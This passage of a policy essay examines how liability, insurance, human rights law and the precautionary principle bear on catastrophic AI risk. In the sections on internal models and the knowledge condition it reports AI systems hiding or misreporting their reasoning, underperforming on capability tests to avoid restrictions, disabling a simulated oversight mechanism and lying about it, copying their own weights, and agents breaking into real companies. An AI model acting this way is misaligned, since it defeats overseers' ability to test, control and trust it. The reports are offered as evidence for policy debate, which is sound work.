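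Compulsory insurance would raise the limit. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's proposal that developers carry more cover as their models gain dangerous capabilities. The insurer would charge for the risk before any accident, and it could refuse to cover a developer that skipped basic precautions. With $200 billion of cover, a fair premium for the accident in the example would be about $20 million, which is ten times what the uninsured developer would expect to lose but still less than the cost of the test.

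For harms too large to insure, Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. When carelessness that could have caused a catastrophe causes a smaller accident instead, one the developer can afford to pay for, the court would also charge the developer for the risk of the catastrophe. Suppose skipping a safety test risks a catastrophe and also creates a 1-in-100 chance of a minor accident. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, the developer would expect to pay $100 million for skipping the test, so it would run the test if that cost less.

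A court would have to rely on disputed forecasts to set that sum, and $10 billion is a strange penalty for a minor accident. A developer might also prevent the small accidents that trigger the damages while doing little about the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable one. The AISI incident illustrates another gap. Such a warning ought to change a developer's behaviour, but nobody suffered damage that a court could compensate.

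Writers disagree about how much liability can achieve. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, that obeying AI legislation should not shield them, and that liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, and the arithmetic above supports their view, since even a generous insurance requirement left the developer with too little reason to run a worthwhile test.

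Bankruptcy limits what a company can pay, but it doesn't reduce the company's duty to be careful. A driver with no money has the same duty to brake for pedestrians as any other driver.

### If a rival would do it anyway

Developers have a further reply, which would apply even if they accepted everything so far. It goes like this:

1. If this company doesn't build a more powerful system, a rival will build one almost as soon.
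2. The rival will be less careful.
3. So if this company holds back, nobody will be safer, and people may be in more danger.
4. A company has no duty to make a costly sacrifice that makes nobody safer.
5. So this company has no duty to hold back.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* is the classic treatment of the excuse in its title. It mentions a scientist who agrees to develop chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would otherwise take the job. In its best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has obviously harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a difference that any villager would notice, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that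 we should count each bandit's share of the harm, however small.

This disposes of the excuse that a company adds only a little to a large danger. The weapons scientist has a better excuse, since a replacement would do all the same work. Glover thought people who use this second excuse tend to overlook side effects, such as how one person's refusal influences others. He also discussed a principle he took from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person who can't keep an evil out of the world can still refuse to let it enter through him. A company that followed this principle would not contribute to the danger. But the people at risk might prefer it to keep developing AI if that made them safer, so whether it should do so depends largely on whether the first two premises are true.

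Amodei defends a version of the first one in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that if one company holds back, others will build the technology "nearly as fast". He thinks authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop. He fears they would use AI to dominate others, which building it carefully would not prevent. He does see room for a modest slowdown. Denying rivals advanced chips would give democracies a lead of a few years, and they could use part of it to build AI more carefully.

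The claim about authoritarian countries is a forecast about an unprecedented situation. Amodei distrusts confident predictions about AI systems' behaviour for much the same reason, so perhaps he should be less confident in this one too. "Nearly as fast" also implies some delay, and even a few months would be valuable if researchers used them well.

Each company that uses this argument may sincerely believe that all its rivals are more careless, but at most one can be right. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains that someone who believes others will take a risk anyway sees little harm in taking it too. So a group of developers could all deploy dangerous systems even though none of them would have done so if it were the only one deciding. For such a group, the argument is mainly a reason to seek a rule that binds them all.

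Even if both premises are true, people aren't necessarily safer when the careful company builds. Suppose its next model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and a rival's carries 4%. If the careful company's success kept the rival out, the risk would fall from 4% to 2%. But rivals rarely give up because a more careful competitor exists. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or about 5.9%. The careful company then makes everyone less safe, unless its presence also cuts the rival's risk roughly in half.

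Amodei thinks a careful company can improve how other developers behave, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". Other developers can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they copy its practices when they see recruits choosing Anthropic because of them. He adds that well-built AI can help defend against badly built AI. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is thereby encouraging rivals to race towards superintelligence, while the safety standards it encourages them to copy are still far too low.

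The strategy is also hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint changes nothing. If rivals copy Anthropic's testing because recruits and customers admire it, they might copy a slower pace for the same reason. They would be less eager to slow down, because that is a bigger sacrifice than adopting a new test, but Anthropic's example would still have some influence.

By November 2026 Amodei had partly moved away from his January position that substantially slowing the technology was untenable. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is hard to reconcile with the rival argument, since rivals could carry on in that case too.

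Anthropic had meanwhile held back a little on its own. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. One rise proves little, but it suggests that investors don't always punish restraint.

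Häggström's reply in *Full speed ahead!* returns to consent and doesn't address the prediction about rivals. He fears that Amodei's view of his own role could lead Amodei to launch a superintelligence without asking anyone else, and he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. In his taxi analogy, a passenger hasn't agreed to the jump just because the next driver would also have tried it. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the argument that the passengers will cross the gap in one taxi or another and should at least have the better driver, whom they might well choose if asked.

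The rival argument concerns only whether to build, so it does not justify exposing strangers to uncontrolled agents during a test, or failing to tell them afterwards. Nor does it excuse a company from spending more on safety research that causes no delay.

### What companies say about pausing alone

Companies have put versions of the argument into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the decision and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause at the time, on the ground that its contribution to the risk would be small if a rival was already endangering the world.

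Glover's bandits could make the same argument about taking a single bean. In the example above, the careful company's 2% risk is lower than its rival's 4%, but it is still very large to impose on eight billion people.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, separating the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended to the whole industry. The current version remains voluntary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing another policy on how fast AI research should go, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough. None of these provisions commits a company to stay paused while its rivals go ahead.

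### Release, internal use or no training at all

Some of the people who know these systems best doubt that their employers are careful enough. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Her Axios article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who told her that the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. The report doesn't establish what share of the staff holds any of these views.

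One proposal is to restrict future frontier models to internal use. This would prevent criminals from misusing a released product and give researchers longer to study each model. It would protect third parties less, because the models that reached Hugging Face were unreleased, and AISI was running Mythos 5 with settings that no customer could buy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

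Keeping models internal would also change who benefits. The public would still face any danger from companies losing control of the models, but the companies would decide which benefits to share, perhaps through scientific discoveries or specialised products. On Hansson's criterion, keeping models internal could be harder to justify than releasing them, unless it made the danger much smaller. It would also give the companies more power over everyone else, since only their staff could use the most capable systems.

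Six days after Mills's report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For employees who want training itself to stop, a pause in releases comes too late in the process. If a model can endanger strangers during training and testing, its developer has to decide before training starts whether the model is safe enough, when nobody yet knows what it will be able to do.

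## What states owe to the people they protect

Governments can bind every company in their territory at once, which no developer can do. A developer that pauses alone has to worry about its rivals, but a law could require them all to pause, or to admit inspectors before training starts. Under the argument's second premise, those with the power to prevent serious harm owe care to the people exposed to it. Human rights law already imposes a duty of this kind on states, and judges have been deciding for nearly thirty years what a state must know, and how close a danger must be, before it has to act.

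### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights interprets it as both a ban on unjustified killing and a "positive obligation" on states to protect people from other dangers. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), this obligation requires states to have general rules that protect life, and sometimes requires officials to act against a particular threat.

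The leading case on particular threats concerned a London teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In 1988 Paget-Lewis shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family complained that the police had missed a series of warnings. In *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities breach their duty if they "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to the life of identified people and didn't take reasonable steps to avoid it. The family lost by 17 votes to three. As the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom* explains, they could not point to a decisive stage at which the police should have known that their lives were in such danger.

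The judges set a demanding test because they did not want to impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police, who have limited resources and can't predict what everyone will do. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes an English court that understood "real and immediate" to mean a very high degree of risk. But a state can't escape the duty by refusing to assess the risk, because the Court treats that assessment as part of the duty. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* argues that what a state "ought to have known" is partly a judgment about how much we can reasonably expect of it.

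The Court has been stricter about dangerous activities. In May 1991, experts warned that a rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul, had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The city council resisted a recommendation to bring the tip up to standard and an attempt to close it temporarily. The tip exploded in April 1993. According to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, the resulting landslide of refuse killed 39 people, including nine members of Maşallah Öneryıldız's family.

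The explosion came almost two years after the warning, and nobody could have predicted the day. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found that the danger had been real and immediate all along, so "immediate" meant something closer to "possible at any time" than "about to happen". The court also found that the authorities knew or ought to have known about the danger. A gas-extraction system could have been effective without excessive expense.

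The Öneryıldız judgment also requires states to regulate the licensing, setup, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities in general, and to inform the public about the risks. The duty to protect can apply even when the police could not have identified the victims beforehand. In a Finnish case, officers had not confiscated a student's gun before he carried out a school shooting, although his internet posts cast doubt on his fitness to have one. The posts contained no specific threat, but the Court stressed that guns are dangerous enough to require rigorous safeguards for society as a whole.

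A state that authorises a dangerous activity must reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum, but need not eliminate it. If it has adequate rules and enforces them, it does not violate the right to life just because one careless employee causes an accident.

### The Swiss climate case

Climate change is a better comparison for AI in that the danger is global and many states contribute to it. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women (average age 73) complained that Switzerland was doing too little about emissions and that heatwaves endangered them. The Court ruled in the association's favour, but it rejected the complaints of four individual women because they had not shown that they were exposed intensely enough to the effects of climate change.

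It did so under Article 8, the right to private and family life, which also covers serious effects on health and wellbeing. The judges said Article 2 would require a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable" threat to life, reasonably close in place and time. They called it "more questionable" whether the Swiss case met this test and left the point undecided.

Under the ruling, a state must set binding targets and a timetable for reducing emissions, keep the targets up to date with the best evidence, and act in good time. It has little freedom to weaken the aim but a lot of freedom in how to achieve it.

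The Court also rejected two excuses that are familiar from the debate about AI. Switzerland noted that it produces only a small share of the world's emissions and that other states must act too. The judges replied that a state can't evade its own responsibility by pointing to others. They also didn't require proof that Swiss action would have prevented the harm. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the damage.

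But the judges had unusually solid evidence. They relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings neither Switzerland nor the other governments taking part in the case disputed. The judges also repeated that a person can complain about a future violation only in highly exceptional circumstances, and that "mere suspicion or conjecture" is not enough.

### Are states already obliged to regulate AI?

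In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to act against the risk of extinction from AI.

1. AI might cause human extinction, though experts disagree about how likely this is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to guard against serious or irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law, and it isn't confined to the environment.
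3. The principle informs the right to life, so states must protect people from grave threats even if those threats are uncertain or some way off.
4. This duty covers threats from private companies and harm to people in other countries.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

They cite the Court's requirements for dangerous activities, from licensing to supervision, but do not propose specific regulations. They would also like to require developers to show that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

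### Is precaution part of international law?

Lawyers dispute the second premise more than any other. In its favour, treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, fish stocks, biodiversity and hazardous chemicals all contain some version of precaution, and the EU's courts also apply precaution to public health and consumer safety.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the opposing authorities, mostly in footnotes. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, precaution applied only to the environment. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea identified only a "trend" towards making precaution binding on all states by custom.

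In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, confirmed that states must exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. The opinion is not binding, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance. States must use all the means reasonably available to them, though they don't have to succeed. Due diligence includes assessing risks, notifying and consulting other states where appropriate, and taking "appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures". States owe this duty to the whole international community, not only to a neighbour that suffers damage, as Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains.

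*ICJ Advisory Opinion*, an article published by Earth.org, lists precaution among the guiding principles that the judges treated as part of the applicable law. This partly supports Druzin and colleagues, because a state that waits for certainty before looking into a serious danger is now harder to defend. But the duty in the opinion concerns the environment, and the judges called the standard of care "stringent" because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established". The risk of extinction from AI is not, so an advocate who borrows the strict standard from climate law also needs comparable evidence.

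An older rule may suit AI better than the environmental duty that grew out of it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the judges held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Albania was liable to Britain because it had failed to warn of mines in its waters, which killed British sailors. Under this rule, a government that knows a company's AI agents are breaking into foreign computer systems probably has to act, whatever the legal status of precaution. Because the rule depends on knowledge, it gives much weaker support for a duty to prevent a speculative catastrophe.

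### Private companies and people abroad

States must regulate private hospitals and factories because patients and neighbours have a right to life, and the Court applies this duty to any activity, "whether public or not", that may endanger life. The duty therefore covers AI that may endanger life, even though private companies build almost all the leading systems. Human rights treaties bind states, so a company such as OpenAI may have no direct obligations under them, but states are still obliged to protect the public from the dangers it creates.

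National borders are a bigger obstacle. On the same day as the Swiss ruling, the Court threw out Duarte Agostinho, a case in which six young people from Portugal complained about the emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries. Cornerstone Barristers' *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal* explains that, under the Convention, a state does not owe duties to a person abroad merely because its decisions affect that person. According to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Extraterritorial Human Rights and Climate Change at the ECtHR*, the judges feared turning the Convention into a "global climate change treaty".

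Druzin and colleagues rely instead on a 2017 advisory opinion from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which concluded that states can be held responsible when activities in their territory cause significant environmental damage that harms people abroad. Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) confirms that this court and the UN's child rights committee disagree with the European Court of Human Rights. The fourth premise is therefore true only in some legal systems.

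The argument for preventing extinction hardly depends on whether states owe protection to people abroad, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the residents of the state where it began. If the United States owes its own residents protection from an AI system that could cause such a catastrophe, the measures that protect them will protect Germans and Kenyans too. Duties to people abroad matter much more for lesser harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals in one foreign country.

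Druzin and colleagues hope that campaigners can use human rights courts to test what states owe, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, are largely beyond those courts' reach. The United States is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and has never ratified the American one. It has ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights but doesn't accept individual complaints under it. China has signed that treaty without ratifying it. Druzin and colleagues also argue that the right to life binds all states by custom, but even if they're right, an American who thinks the US government is neglecting this duty has no international court to go to.

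### How near is the danger?

The argument would fail the test from Osman, because nobody can identify a moment at which AI is about to kill particular people. Druzin and colleagues reply that the test applies to policing and that other bodies accept that more distant threats can also create a duty to protect. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, adopted guidance that requires states to address "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, even if nobody dies. The guidance explicitly endorses precaution for environmental threats.

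They also cite Daniel Billy v. Australia, in which the committee considered rising seas that might make islands in the Torres Strait uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The case is less helpful than it looks, because the majority found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly on the ground that Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A state could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence, but that argument weakens as the forecast time shortens, and it assumes that the state is using the time to protect them.

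The European cases are only a partial guide to AI, because the Court has treated a raised chance of future death as enough for Article 2 to apply in some cases but not others. In 2025 it accepted that years of illegal waste dumping and burning in Italy had created an imminent risk to long-term residents of the affected towns. In an earlier case from Malta, it held that Article 2 did not cover shipyard workers exposed to asbestos whose current illnesses were neither life-threatening nor certain to lead to cancer. In the cases where the risk was enough, the authorities usually already had an official finding about the danger.

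Governments now have similar warnings about some AI dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the state, and agents in its own tests attacked real targets in July 2026. An agent that can break into a company might also break into a hospital. This resembles the warning about the tip in Ümraniye, where experts identified how the disaster could happen but not when. A European government that received such a warning and made no rules for testing or containing these agents would have a weak defence if somebody later died.

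Extinction fits this pattern less well because experts still dispute how AI would cause it, and AI has no body with the standing of the climate panel. The argument better supports a narrower duty to investigate the risk. It does not establish that states already have a settled legal duty to prevent extinction. If leading researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at several per cent, a state that declines even to assess the risk is not exercising due diligence on any of the readings above. What the state must do after that depends on what it finds. None of these rulings comes close to requiring a ban on superintelligence.

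### What else states owe

People also look to their governments for prosperity, security and the freedom to invent and trade. The right to life can itself be a reason to use AI as well as to restrain it. UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, has encouraged states to use AI to protect that right, for example by containing outbreaks of disease. A court would expect a government to consider all these interests, and would allow it a wide choice of measures.

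Critics of regulation appeal to these other duties. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the certain benefits of AI with an existential risk on which there is no consensus. He would postpone any regulation of that risk until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warn that precaution would slow growth over exaggerated fears. These are reasonable objections to a ban or a long delay, but they are much less persuasive against requiring developers to report accidents and open their models to testing, because regulators would learn more from those reports and tests.

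National security is a more serious competing concern, because it protects the same people from a different danger. When Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, his new order called for the United States to "retain global leadership". The US Treasury has similarly argued that America can't pause AI development because China won't. If a hostile state could use more advanced AI to attack Americans, falling behind might itself be a failure to protect them.

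The Swiss ruling does not fully answer this. Cutting Switzerland's emissions does not make its residents more exposed to other countries' emissions, but a country that slows its AI development alone could become more exposed to the countries that don't. So the fear of China is more than an excuse, and a court might well accept it as a reason not to require a unilateral halt.

Fear of a race with China does not excuse every failure to protect the public. Tighter security at AI laboratories, for example, protects people from escaping agents and also makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal the models. Fear of a race is also a reason to negotiate, so a government that cites China as its reason for not slowing down should at least be trying to reach an agreement with China. The International Court of Justice links the duty to prevent environmental harm to a duty to cooperate, because states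 acting separately may achieve nothing meaningful.

### What governments have done so far

No major government has accepted a legal duty to prevent extinction from AI. The main measures in Europe and the United States recognise narrower duties, and they protect different people.

| Measure | Duty it recognises | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To assess and reduce risks before and during use | People in the EU |
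| California's SB 53 | To publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The public, and staff who raise concerns |
| New York's RAISE Act | To publish safety plans and report incidents quickly | The public |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | None that binds developers | The nation, through early government access |
| US export controls, June 2026 | To keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands abroad | US national security |

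The EU's AI law comes closest to what the European Court of Human Rights requires for dangerous activities. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Since August 2025, it has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the voluntary code that helps them comply includes loss of control among these. This partly answers Druzin and colleagues' objection in early 2025 that the law does not directly confront extinction.

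A separate set of duties covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses like hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Such a delay mostly hurts people whom biased systems harm now. The proposal left the duties on systemic risk largely unchanged.

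California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The new law requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because some of the worst incidents so far involved unreleased models. But a developer with a poor plan can comply by publishing it and following it, so the law helps people judge the danger without giving them much protection.

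In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed that June would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version would have recognised a duty not to endanger the public as well as a duty to inform it. The changes Hochul negotiated brought the law closer to California's.

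The federal government has been less consistent. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly did not require licensing. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

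These events undermine the claim that the United States can't stop a dangerous release, but they don't show that it has accepted a duty to do so. If a government can choose whether to use this power and need not publish its reasons, people depend on its judgment, much as they already depend on the developers'. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The residents of Ümraniye had a right to know what the experts had found under the rubbish tip, and it is hard to see why people exposed to frontier AI should have a weaker right. Export controls also do little for people outside the United States, who may lose access to a model but still be exposed to an accident in the laboratory that keeps it.

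## The precautionary principle and whether AI meets its conditions

The precautionary principle has many versions, so lawyers who dispute whether it binds states also have to specify which one they mean. All of them express the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version. A harm condition describes the damage to avoid, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence is needed that an activity could cause it, and a remedy states what to do. Both "if an AI model might conceivably kill a million people, ban it" and "if tests suggest that a model gives biased medical advice, warn its users" have this structure.

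### The Rio and Wingspread versions

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a more demanding one at the Wingspread conference in the United States. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reprints both.

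| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Knowledge | "Lack of full scientific certainty" | Some causes and effects "not fully established scientifically" |
| Remedy | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" | Somebody should take precautions, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |

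The Rio Declaration is the standard example of a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. A strong version, such as the Wingspread Statement, requires action against an uncertain threat. Under the weak version, a company may not skip a safety test because nobody has proved its model dangerous, but it may skip the test because it costs too much. Wingspread would require the company to take some precaution in either case. Turner and Hartzell complain that Wingspread leaves open who must act and who must pay.

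The third premise of the case for AI safety, that uncertainty does not cancel the duty of care, is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Anyone who wants to stop AI development because it might be catastrophic needs a stronger version.

### Choice, evidence and procedure

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the results are ambiguous. If precaution is a rule of choice, it determines what the developer should do, such as add safeguards before release. Several companies added safeguards before release in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce. Some philosophers state the rule formally, for instance as always picking the option with the least bad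 worst case.

As a rule of evidence, precaution means the developer should assume that the model could help. Toxicologists follow a similar rule when they set a limit for humans by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100. As a rule of procedure, precaution governs how people reach the decision. For example, the developer might have to show its results to outside reviewers, and regulators might refuse to accept "nobody has proved it dangerous" as an argument.

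The rule of evidence is controversial because it seems to recommend bias. Scientists normally guard against false positives, such as announcing a link between a chemical and cancer that doesn't exist. A regulator has more reason to fear false negatives, since people may die if she wrongly declares something safe. Critics reply that anyone who habitually discounts reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. But a regulator can act as if something were dangerous without believing that it is, just as toxicologists divide the dose found safe in rats by 100 to set a limit for humans without believing that humans are 100 times as sensitive.

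Reassuring results from AI tests are also open to a doubt that doesn't arise with chemicals, because a model can underperform on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

### Which harms are serious enough

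The Wingspread statement covers harm of any size, and Turner and Hartzell wonder whether it would apply to someone who uses a little weed killer in a kitchen garden. Applied to AI, it might cover harm as minor as a chatbot spoiling a dinner. At the other extreme, the philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols defends a principle that covers only catastrophes, which she defines as outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely. The Rio wording falls between the two, covering damage that is serious *or* irreversible. Mass unemployment would therefore meet its harm condition even if workers eventually found new jobs.

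Some serious AI harms can be addressed without a precautionary principle. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, and ordinary laws against known dangers can deal with that. Precaution matters where people disagree about whether a harm will happen, as with AI helping people make biological weapons, or loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. This makes it irreversible by definition, so only its plausibility is in doubt.

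Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk fits the principle less easily, because each of the small harms that make it up may be too minor to meet the harm condition. A regulator who assessed each harm separately would then never take precautions, even if together the harms amounted to a catastrophe. The regulator would have to apply the condition to the whole pattern, which is harder to observe and not caused by any single developer.

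### More than a bare possibility

Anyone can imagine a disaster, so the knowledge condition has to exclude some imagined disasters. Manson considers a "catastrophe principle" with the weakest possible condition, under which the mere possibility that an activity will be catastrophic requires a remedy. His objection resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, there is a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, so the same reasoning also counts against belief.

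Precautions face the same problem, because any precaution could conceivably cause a catastrophe. Suppose governments halt AI development to prevent extinction. A pandemic might then kill everyone, and the cancelled AI system might have found the cure. The catastrophe principle would both require and forbid the halt.

The usual reply is to count only realistic threats. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made this a condition of his version of the principle in 2006, and Hopster (2021) develops it in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health. The harm would be enormous if the fear were justified, but the fear has no credible scientific basis, so regulators may ignore it. Hopster also accepts that the worse a harm would be, the less evidence we need before taking precautions, but only for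 threats that already count as realistic. Otherwise someone could justify any precaution by describing a bad enough outcome.

It is hard to say how realistic a threat must be for the precautionary principle to apply. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the standard is too high, the principle will apply only once scientists have largely settled the question, leaving little uncertainty for it to address. The philosopher David Resnik proposes judging a threat by the scientific arguments for it, including whether it fits with what researchers already know and whether it has precedents or close analogies.

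Loss of control meets this test fairly well. Bengio and colleagues explain that it would require AI systems that can escape control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. Researchers have seen early signs of the first two in the laboratory. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another experiment, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights.

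These experiments encouraged bad behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. The following summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack a real company. Some sceptics expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, but in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, catching it took about three days.

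This evidence does not show that an AI system could exterminate humanity, and the argument that one could remains largely theoretical. But the fear of 5G was never supported by a comparable record of partial failures. Loss of control therefore seems to be a realistic possibility, which is all the knowledge condition requires, and experts take extinction seriously as one possible outcome.

Hopster's answer to a puzzle from the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson suggests that the poor quality of the expert forecasts is not itself a reason for caution, though some advocates might claim it is. If an unreliable model predicts that the sea will rise by at most one metre, its unreliability is a reason to prepare for two. But weaker evidence for one particular outcome, such as a rise of exactly one metre, makes that outcome less plausible. Extinction is a particular outcome, and there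 is little beyond it to prepare for, so weak evidence for it should make people less worried.

The effect may be too small to reassure anyone. If an argument implies a 10% chance of extinction and has a one-in-five chance of being sound, the probability of extinction is still at least 2%.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In politics, the knowledge condition usually comes up as a demand for "evidence-based" regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had told him there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until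 researchers understood the "marginal risks" of AI, the dangers it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a milder position, asking for strong evidence of a risk only where the policy would be "highly committal".

Casper and colleagues object that the existing evidence is a biased sample, though they don't deny that evidence matters. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also find some harms much easier to measure than others. A long run of success can be misleading too, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights.

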